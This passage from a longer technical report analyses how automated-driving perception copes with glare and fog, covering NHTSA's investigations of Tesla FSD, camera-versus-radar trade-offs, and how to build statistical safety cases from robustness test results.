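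Engineers can require several flags in a row before the car sounds an alarm. Requiring three would cut false alarms to about one every 280 hours if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't, because something that causes one false flag, such as a tunnel wall, is still there a second later. Waiting for three flags also delays a correct warning by at least two seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres. It may be better to make the response stronger as certainty increases. The car could ease off the accelerator after one flag, which does little harm if the flag is wrong, and sound an alarm only when later checks confirm it.

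Drivers notice when a car slows for no reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes complaints of "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The car typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and, after removing duplicates, counted about 25,900 incidents in all, but it identified no crashes. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports fell to three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case on 29 June, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

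These were braking errors rather than false visibility warnings, but they put the same pressure on the manufacturer. Thousands of owners complain about false alarms, while the manufacturer may learn of a missed pedestrian only after a crash. A company that responds only to complaints will tend to make its system less sensitive.

### How much time a driver needs

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. If it warns the driver two seconds before impact, 56 metres remain. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before braking, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 64, so the driver needs 106 metres to stop. With the two-second warning, the car would still be travelling at about 89 km/h when it hit the obstacle.

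The warning has to come at least 3.8 seconds before impact, and earlier if the road is wet or the driver is looking elsewhere.

| Driver and road, at 100 km/h | Distance needed | Latest useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 1.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 106 m | 3.8 s before impact |
| Reacts in 1.5 s, wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 138 m | 5.0 s |
| Reacts in 3 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 148 m | 5.3 s |
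| Reacts in 3 s, wet road | 180 m | 6.5 s |

The car's delay in issuing a warning adds to the driver's stopping distance. Suppose the car rounds a bend into low sun and the glare hides a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The attentive driver on the dry road needs 106 metres to stop, which leaves 44 metres, or 1.6 seconds, for the software to recognise the glare and issue the warning. If the software takes 1.1 seconds, the car stops with about 14 metres to spare. If the engineers have added a further two seconds of confirmation to suppress false alarms, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 81 km/h.

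The software can meet such a deadline only by warning about the glare itself, without waiting to detect an obstacle. A camera impaired by glare usually detects a stopped car too late for a useful warning.

### When the car has to respond by itself

An automated driving system doesn't have to wait for a supervising driver to react. With a delay of half a second, it could stop from 100 km/h in 78 metres. But it has to brake with sensors that have just become unreliable. Braking at a gentler 4 metres per second squared takes about seven seconds, during which the car depends on its remaining sensors, its map and the last reliable positions of the vehicles around it.

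Slowing down is often better than stopping. A car stopped on a foggy motorway is an obstacle, so the system should slow to a speed that suits its current detection distance and stop only if it can't find such a speed. To keep the car from repeatedly slowing down and speeding up in patchy mist, engineers can make it slow as soon as visibility falls but speed up only after visibility has stayed higher for, say, 30 seconds.

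Level 3 systems can ask a person to take over, but UN Regulation 157 generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 100 km/h the car covers 278 metres in that time, so in a sudden fog bank it needs to slow down as well as request a takeover.

Even that request is impossible in a vehicle with no controls. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which lack a permanently attached steering wheel and pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified them under the federal safety standards. The audit doesn't concern visibility, but a Cybercab passenger could not respond to a yellow warning icon by taking control.

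### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), now sold as "FSD (Supervised)", is a driver assistance system. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD (PE24031) after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

That crash, near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, involved a 2021 Model Y (Fortune, 2024). The police account in *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona* resembles the low-sun example used for the engineering standards. Just after 5 p.m., two vehicles had collided on Interstate 17, partly because of glare. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help with traffic. The Tesla hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. Police said the sun was in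 the Tesla driver's eyes and did not charge the driver. Police date the crash to 27 November and NHTSA to the 28th, perhaps because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in universal time.

Tesla filed its report of the crash with NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to its degradation detection. In October 2025, NHTSA addressed late reporting as a separate issue, telling Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found many reports filed several months or more after the crashes.

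On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), traces the problem to mid-2021, when Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone and introduced a degradation detection system. The document opening the engineering analysis, which has the same title, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million, including newer model years. It reports nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

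In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings where FSD warned late or not at all. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and Tesla identified no likely effect on the other six. In March NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

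The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate for glare or fog would require knowing how far the cars drove in those conditions.

None of this is a finding that FSD is defective. Just Auto describes an engineering analysis as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall, but the agency can also close an analysis without one. It closed the phantom-braking case without a recall at the preliminary stage.

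### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. It defines the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". It counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, even if the system switched itself off just before impact. Most of the technical requests would make a sensible checklist for building a degradation detector.

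| Request | Subject | What Tesla had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Exposure | Mileage for each month, by driving mode and model |
| 7 | Delays | Time from an obscuration coming into view to recognition, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement |
| 8 | Range | Maximum distances for detection and for classification in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
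| 13 | Alerts | Trigger threshold, image or sound, duration, and whether a driver can suppress the alert |
| 15 | The detector's accuracy | Size of the datasets, number of examples with fog, glare and dust, thresholds, and counts of right and wrong answers |
| 16 | False alarms | Changes made to reduce needless braking, and any effect on missed detections |

With the answers to requests 7 and 8, NHTSA could calculate stopping distances for FSD. If the system detects a stopped car from 60 metres in glare, it can't stop from 100 km/h however quickly it reacts, so it has to slow down or warn the driver long before it detects the car. NHTSA asks how severe each condition is, using measures such as visibility range or fog density. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions and on what basis.

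In Request 7, investigators also ask which conditions the system "cannot recognize". A manufacturer can answer that only if it has tested its detector on conditions it fails to recognize. In Request 15, investigators ask for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". An investigator can quickly see whether ten pictures labelled "glare" resemble the glare in the crashes.

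The agency also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms. But a silent icon reaches only a driver who is looking at the screen, and at 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres for each second the driver takes to notice it. In Request 12, the agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla says that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk answers a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight with "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe such statements have less reason to watch the road when visibility drops, so they take longer to react.

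The letter's mileage request doesn't separate glare or fog from clear weather, so the data can't give a crash rate for those conditions. The letter also limits reduced visibility to conditions the vehicle "cannot clear". That may leave out ordinary rain and darkness, which NHTSA notes wipers and headlights may clear. Headlights help, but a network can still miss many people at night, as Mahin and colleagues found when they tested detectors.

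Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. On 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including those on crash details, alerts and needless braking (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers on delays and detection distances were still due on 12 August. The memo is the latest known filing in the case. Tesla may ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so the distances may never become public.

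Tesla has settled the family's lawsuit over the Arizona crash without a trial. The terms are secret, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla said it had changed the cameras on older vehicles and was still working with regulators.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar or lidar?

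The most striking of the 24 requests, according to Electrek (2026), concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and wants the emails, tests and data behind it. Judging by the title alone, Tesla could have written the document to argue for radar, to examine an argument for it or to describe a single test.

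Musk and Tesla's engineers have long defended the camera-only design publicly. They argue that people drive by sight and roads suit drivers who can see, so good enough cameras and software should be able to do the same. Additional sensors cost money, and when radar and camera disagree, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. A wrong choice can make the car brake for a bridge or ignore a lorry. Tesla also relies on the size of its fleet, which drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, according to one post in NHTSA's list. This gives the company an enormous supply of unusual scenes for training.

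In April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network reads the image sensor's raw values rather than a processed picture, which could help. Suppose a sensor counts from 0 to 4,095, and the glare around a pedestrian measures 3,900 while her coat measures 3,850. An ordinary picture with 256 brightness levels reduces that difference of 50 to about 3. But if the glare drives every pixel to 4,095, the sensor records no difference for software to use. Raw values also can't restore light that fog or dust has scattered on the way to the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and which cars have the feature.

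The main argument for radar is that it keeps working in glare and fog. It could have helped in the further crashes in which FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, since car radar is best at following vehicles. Lidar would help in glare, though much less in fog. A second kind of sensor also makes degradation easier to detect, because the software can compare the two. In a camera-only car, all the cameras facing the sun may fail together.

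Radar might still not have saved the woman in Arizona. Many older car radars ignore stationary objects at highway speed to avoid reacting to signs and bridges, and they struggle to pick out a person beside a stopped car. Newer imaging radars have finer resolution. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, says Musk conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available at the time. It also mentions earlier reports that Tesla engineers had warned of rain and sun blinding the cameras. These accounts are second-hand, and even a confirmed quotation would be weaker evidence than a measured detection distance.

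Phantom braking offers a test of Tesla's claim that conflicting sensors cause trouble. Removing radar should have reduced needless braking if radar was a main source of it, but NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the switch to cameras alone. Publicity also drove some of the complaints, and later software largely fixed the problem without restoring radar. The record therefore doesn't support blaming radar or concluding that cameras alone can't be made to brake sensibly.

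The corruption benchmarks showed that adding a sensor doesn't automatically make a system more robust, and NHTSA doesn't mention a missing radar in describing the alleged defect. A camera-only car could address NHTSA's concern by recognising glare within a second and slowing down, as a careful driver does, but it would then drive slowly on many winter afternoons. Radar is most useful to a manufacturer that wants its cars to maintain speed in glare or fog, or to operate without a driver. For those purposes, the argument for adding radar looks stronger than the argument for leaving it out.

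Tesla may already have the data for a fairer comparison than outsiders can make. The July letter asks Tesla for any validation in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 switch, and for comparisons between configurations. If engineers drove cars with and without radar towards the same target in the same glare, the difference in detection distance would show how much the radar contributed.

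## Turning robustness results into a safety argument

Tesla and NHTSA could measure the difference in detection distance by driving cars with and without radar into the same glare. But an authority has to judge the risk of death and injury, so a manufacturer has to show how often a short detection distance, or a poor score in artificial fog, would lead to someone being hit.

### The steps between a score and a claim about harm

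Safety cases often don't explain how a perception network's performance affects the safety of the vehicle. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier template with two sample claims, that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not connect the detection rate to the crash rate.

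Their own template connects such claims by multiplying probabilities for each hazardous scenario and adding up the results:

crash rate = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(hazardous misses in that scenario) × P(crash after those misses)

They also add an allowance for scenarios that nobody has listed. It could be based on a list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the US, leaving 0.6% uncovered. But that list describes crashes by human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that people don't.

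Here is the chain for the fog example, with invented figures.

| Step | Frequency | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car has to brake for a pedestrian | Once per 1,000 km | Traffic recordings |
| It happens in fog | 1 in 100 | Local weather and traffic records |
| The track comes late or not at all | 1 in 1,000 | Tests in fog |
| The pedestrian dies | 1 in 20 | Collision models and accident data |

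Together these give one death per 2 billion kilometres. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, or 15% of the EU's indicative limit for all causes. If fog also makes up 1% of driving time, the rate during fog is 15 times the limit. A corruption test provides evidence only for the third row.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) fills in the template with numbers from an actual network. It assumes a safety-relevant situation every 500 metres, finds hazardous misperceptions in 23% of them, and conservatively assumes that each one causes a crash, which gives a crash about every 2.2 kilometres. A team that cannot estimate the probability that a misperception causes a crash has to set it to 1, and then needs a far lower miss rate to reach an acceptable crash rate.

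The third row is also harder than it looks, because a test usually scores single frames, while a crash takes a run of missed detections. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle with varying detection errors. Detecting the vehicle in a larger share of frames prevented more collisions only until that share reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more. Salay and colleagues therefore vary the formula that links single-frame errors to runs of errors, depending on the cause. They treat position errors from rain as independent from frame to frame, but not errors from a car's reflective paint. The assumption about rain is too optimistic if a drop stays on the lens.

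### Weighting misses by exposure

Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters in clear air and 1 in 100 in fog, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. In a million encounters, it would miss 99 of the 990,000 in clear air and 100 of the 10,000 in fog, so about half of all misses would happen in fog.

A test with the same mix of conditions as the traffic would probably not reveal this. Among 3,000 encounters, about 30 would be in fog, and the chance of seeing no miss in all 3,000 would be 55%. The team has to test fog separately and then apply the weights. Without weights, a test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy encounters would give a miss rate of about 1 in 200, when the rate on the road is about 1 in 5,000. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes a similar point about trains, where a claim to detect 99.9999% of people on the tracks refers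 to people in the expected operating environment.

The 1% for fog has to be a share of encounters with pedestrians, but weather services report hours of fog. Fog often forms around dawn, so a shuttle that serves a school may meet 3% of its pedestrians in fog. That alone would double the total number of misses. Salay and colleagues also warn that conditions can occur together, since rain or snow is more likely to obscure the view when the road is slippery. The car then detects the pedestrian later and needs longer to stop, so a calculation that treats poor visibility and slippery roads as independent understates the risk.

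Excluding fog from the operational design domain reduces exposure to fog but doesn't eliminate it. If the car detects fog in 95% of foggy encounters and stops driving itself, 500 of the 10,000 remain. If the network misses 1 in 100, those 500 encounters add 5 misses. But the fog the car fails to detect may be the fog in which its network performs worst, and at 1 miss in 10 they would add 50.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) ranks test images with weights such as 0.19 for night and 0.11 for glare, and states that these are scores. Glare has a low weight partly because it was rare in the 1,000 frames available. The weights can help a team decide which images to inspect first, but they are not probabilities, so multiplying a miss rate by 0.11 would produce a meaningless number.

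### How many encounters are enough

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/*p* encounters. A team can also allow a miss or two, as long as it decides this before the test.

| Misses allowed | To show fewer than 1 in 100 | To show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
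| 0 | 300 encounters | 30,000 encounters |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |

A detector has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 300 has only a 37% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss.

ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level, but Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard's own example uses 67%. At that level, about 110 encounters would be enough to support the 1-in-100 claim, but a detector exactly at the limit would pass one time in three.

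All these figures count encounters, and video frames are a poor substitute. In the 1.4 metres that the car moves between frames, the pedestrian's coat, the wall behind her and any drop on the lens stay the same. If *m* frames show one encounter and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent frames. With a correlation of 0.9, the eight frames between 30 and 20 metres are worth 1.1. Three recordings of 100 frames each contain 300 frames but may show only three encounters, and three encounters without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 63%.

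Even separate recordings may not be independent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that several scenes in the nuScenes dataset come from the same drive, so there can be fewer independent units than scenes. For fog data, a cautious team would count the different mornings recorded as well as the different people.

The choice of formula matters too. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*), where *m* here is the measured rate and *N* the sample size, and they consider this acceptable above 30 samples. When a test finds no misses, the margin is zero, so 31 samples without a miss would appear to prove that the detector is perfect. The 3/*p* rule gives an upper limit on the miss rate of roughly 1 in 10 for the same data.

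*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how much labelled data it would take to prove directly that perception is safe enough for a whole country's traffic. The calculation starts from German road deaths in 2019 and requires perception to be far safer than human drivers. The most favourable estimate is 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them by hand would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Several of the inputs are guesses, including how much safer an automated car should be. Automatic labelling would lower the cost but not the number of frames.

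### When two sensors miss the same person

Redundant sensors could reduce the amount of testing needed. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 and fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 encounter in 10,000. The team could then test each sensor against the easier 1-in-100 requirement. In the best case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, two independent systems reduce the 1.5 trillion test frames to about 52 million.

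Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause. Shared misses happen in 1 encounter in 1,000, and coincidences among the remaining misses add a little:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

Both sensors miss her in about 1 encounter in 900, eleven times as often as the independent calculation predicts.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of two image classifiers. On handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both trained on the same images and 0.58 when they trained on separate ones. Changing the network's design barely reduced it. With a correlation of 0.58, two detectors that each miss 1 in 100 would both miss in about 1 encounter in 170, so the second would add little. Using different views of the same three-dimensional digits lowered the correlation further, though not enough to treat the errors as independent. These experiments used small classifiers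 rather than a camera and a radar on a road.

Sensors on a car also share causes of failure. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera detectors with three lidar detectors, and all six did better on pedestrians who were more fully visible. A parked van can therefore hide a child from both kinds of sensor. Possenti and colleagues add software delays and calibration errors, which can make the combined sensor data wrong even when each sensor appears to be working. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that engineers can often reduce shared causes of poor performance by using different sensor principles, but can't eliminate them, so they have to model the dependence between sensors.

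Even if two sensors fail independently in any given weather, their failures can be correlated overall because the same weather affects both. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 10 in fog and 1 in 1,000 otherwise, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. Each sensor then misses about 1 pedestrian in 500 overall. Multiplying those overall rates suggests that both sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 1 in 250,000 encounters. Multiplying the rates separately for fog and other weather, then weighting each result by how often those conditions occur, gives about 1 in 9,900, because nearly all the joint misses happen in fog.

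Measuring the dependence directly takes a lot of data. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving the correlation is low enough to get the full benefit of redundancy takes about as much data as testing the whole system without relying on redundancy. A team can still measure the rate of double misses in the conditions where they are most likely, such as fog, and use it in the argument.

### The fog argument in goal-structuring notation

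Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. Goals are the claims, strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence. Context defines the terms and limits, and assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proof. A small argument for the fog example could look like this.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | In daytime fog, late or missing tracks cause an acceptable number of pedestrian deaths |
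| Context C1 | Visibility of at least 50 m, dry road, at most 50 km/h, one named camera and network version |
| Context C2 | "Acceptable" means at most one death per 2 billion km from this cause |
| Strategy S1 | Follow each encounter from detection to braking, then weight by exposure |
| Goal G2 | At most 1 encounter in 1,000 has no confirmed track by 20 m |
| Solution Sn1 | 3,000 independent encounters in real fog without a late track |
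| Solution Sn2 | Artificially fogged recordings with many more people and streets |
| Goal G3 | The car recognises visibility below 50 m and slows down in time |
| Solution Sn3 | Comparison with a calibrated visibility meter, and track tests of the response |
| Goal G4 | The car can stop from 50 km/h within the distance that G2 leaves |
| Solution Sn4 | Braking tests |
| Goal G5 | At most 1% of encounters happen in fog |
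| Solution Sn5 | Local weather and traffic records |
| Assumption A1 | The artificial fog is no easier for the network than real fog |
| Assumption A2 | The people in the tests resemble the people on the route |
| Assumption A3 | The car brakes for a pedestrian once per 1,000 km, and 1 late track in 20 is fatal |

Sn2 contains the corruption results, which extend Sn1 to people and places that the fog tests left out, but only if A1 holds. If the network detects people from 36 metres in artificial fog but from 30 metres in real fog, as in the earlier comparison, A1 is false and the team has to add a safety margin or drop Sn2.

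G3 includes the response as well as the recognition because a safety argument can cover recognition and still omit the response. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) drew a similar argument for an automated lorry whose operational design domain excludes heavy snowfall. Their starting template had goals for measuring the conditions and for recognising that the lorry had left its domain, but they had to add a goal for starting the manoeuvre that brings the lorry to safety.

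They also recommend writing the safety argument alongside the system from the start. A team that collects its evidence first tends to build the argument around whatever it has. Corruption scores are especially tempting to use this way because they are easy to produce and available early.

For the part of the argument about the network, many engineers use AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. It combines reusable GSN patterns with a process in six stages. For the fog example, the team would

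1. define the network's task and the vehicle-level hazard it affects,
2. turn the hazard into requirements for the network, such as G2,
3. specify and check the data,
4. train the network and justify the choice of model,
5. verify it on data that the developers have not used,
6. show that it still meets its requirements inside the car.

According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS requirements always concern performance and robustness. G2 is a performance requirement, and the matching robustness requirement is that G2 holds throughout the conditions in C1. Artificial fog can fill gaps in the training data in the third stage of AMLAS. Fog generated by a different simulation can then test the network in the fifth stage.

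The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking network. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and focusing on the period before release. They also note that GSN shows how an argument fits together but does little to help judge whether the evidence is good enough.

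### Looking for reasons to reject the argument

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, addresses this weakness by making the team search for defeaters, reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. The 2020 manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, reports that older kinds of assurance case were "floundering" when engineers applied them to autonomous systems that use machine learning.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. For G2, this could be a recording in which the car did not track a cyclist until it was 15 metres away, although visibility was 60 metres. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if all 3,000 encounters in Sn1 used the same dummy, they provide little evidence about children.

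The team has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept what remains as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves it to practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough. One simple measure is the number of resolved defeaters, with 18 out of 20 written as "18|20". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites criticism of such counts. In the fog example, the two open defeaters might be that nobody has tested the network on children and that the artificial fog is too easy, and these two would matter more than the other eighteen together.

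Experts also disagree about which doubts about a safety argument are sound. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) analysed two experts' ratings of 171 such doubts, or "defeaters", written by a language model, some of them for an adaptive cruise control. The experts' agreement reached at most 0.442 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they rated the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters, they agreed on 42 of 75, slightly fewer than chance would predict. An authority that relies on a single assessor's opinion is therefore taking a risk, and it helps to agree in advance which answers should cause an argument to be rejected.

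| Question for the manufacturer | Answer that should fail the argument |
|---|---|
| What does the sample size count? | Video frames, or many passes of the same dummy |
| Where does the exposure figure come from? | The share of foggy images in the test set |
| How does each severity level relate to measured weather? | The images look realistic |
| Did the network train on the same simulated weather? | Yes, or nobody knows |
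| How often do two sensors miss the same person? | The product of their overall miss rates |
| When did you set the pass mark? | After seeing the results |
| Does the tested version match the car's camera, network and confidence threshold? | No, but it is similar |
| What does the car do just beyond the weather limit? | It has no way of knowing that it is there |
| Which doubts did you find and leave open? | None |

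The last answer might seem reassuring, but a team that found no defeaters in an argument about fog almost certainly didn't look.

### A noise threshold for each driving task

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) goes further than most robustness studies by tying its results to individual clauses of ISO 21448. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who both work at Nvidia, tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation of it. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded clips, each altered in eight ways (four levels of random noise, darkening, brightening and two levels of fog), for a total of 15,968 tests.

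For each driving task, they found the strongest noise (of levels up to 70) at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. Over all clips, this limit was 50. They then measured how far each altered path departed from the clean one, focusing on the 5,443 tests in which the written explanation changed. The average departure was 21.8 metres in those tests and about 4.1 metres in the rest. They sorted the departures into six bands and classed the top two, which averaged 76 and 124 metres, as high-severity.

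The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and shows how many of each task's tests had both a changed explanation and a high-severity departure.

| Task | Clips | Noise threshold (95% interval) | High-severity share when the explanation changed | High-severity share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
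| Passing | 177 | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersections | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% | 3.1% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the tasks with the highest noise thresholds are not the safest. At stop signals, the model tolerates more noise than in lane keeping, but its departures are more often severe. They therefore propose two limits for each task, one on noise and one on the share of severe departures. The noise threshold becomes part of the operational design domain under clause 5.2 and a triggering condition under clause 7.3. The share of severe departures measures severity under clause 6.4, and the two limits together form the acceptance criterion under clause 6.5. They structure the safety argument as a goal, a strategy, three pieces of evidence and two assumptions.

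The structure is worth copying, but the numbers can't support an approval. The intervals overlap heavily, and stop signals reached a threshold of 70 in only 56% of the random resamples. On the clips with a known task, the overall threshold is 50 because the average error at noise level 70 was 2.214 metres, just over the limit of 2.209. If that error had been half a centimetre smaller, the overall threshold would have been 70, and the claim that a single threshold is too strict for four of the six tasks would not hold.

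The 15% rule also allows larger increases in error on tasks that the model already does badly. At stop signals the error on clean images is 2.47 metres, so it may grow by 37 centimetres. In lane keeping it is 1.31 metres, so it may grow by only 20 centimetres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that failures at intersections and stop signals are rare but large. Yet the explanation changed in 36% of intersection tests and only 26% of lane-keeping tests, which doesn't fit their description of intersection failures as rare.

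The tests also don't measure harm. A path that departs by 76 metres from the clean one may be a harmless stop or a collision, and the study has no data to tell them apart. It doesn't state how much darkness or sensor wear each noise level represents, or the visibility in metres at each fog level. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call their analysis exploratory, describe the severe share as a proxy, and don't say how large a share is acceptable. A manufacturer would have to supply that limit, the exposure to each condition and the probability of a crash before it could use the result in the chain from misses to deaths.

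### Can a team get by with less road testing?

Betschinske and colleagues examine the problem from the other end, starting with an accepted rate of harm and asking how much driving would demonstrate it. Their most straightforward method converts that rate into an accepted rate of hazardous behaviour:

accepted rate of behaviour = accepted rate of harm / (P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe))

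In the fog example, perhaps half of the pedestrians with a late track are still in the car's path, half of those can't get out of the way, and a fifth of those who are hit die, so 1 in 20 late tracks leads to a death. The team may then accept 20 late tracks for every death it accepts, and needs a twentieth of the driving. But these fractions can depend on the car and the weather. If no pedestrian can get out of the way in fog because none can see the car coming, 1 in 10 late tracks leads to a death and the required driving doubles.

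Statistical methods can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Sequential testing lets a team check the result as the data come in, which an ordinary test does not allow. At 99% confidence, it can also shorten the shortest possible test, but only if the team accepts a more than 92% chance that a good system fails. Bayesian methods start with a belief about the miss rate and update it with data. One widely used starting belief, Jeffreys' prior, reduces the number of clean encounters needed for the 1-in-100 claim from 300 to about 190 without adding any evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a starting belief that favours no value, which brings the number back to 300.

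Extreme value analysis seems more promising for perception. The team records how close each encounter came to a miss, rather than only counting misses. If the car confirmed its tracks at 29, 27 and 24 metres, a statistical model of the lowest values can estimate how often the distance would fall below 20 metres. Studies that Betschinske and colleagues review used much less driving to predict collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, although the results depended strongly on the chosen measure of closeness. The method also assumes that bad misses are extreme versions of ordinary ones, which may not hold when a drop of water suddenly hides a pedestrian.

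Replaying old recordings through new software also reduces the amount of driving needed, as long as the sensors stay the same. When the camera changes, the team needs a validated way to convert the old images, and Betschinske and colleagues found none in the scientific literature.

### Risk estimates or a search for weaknesses?

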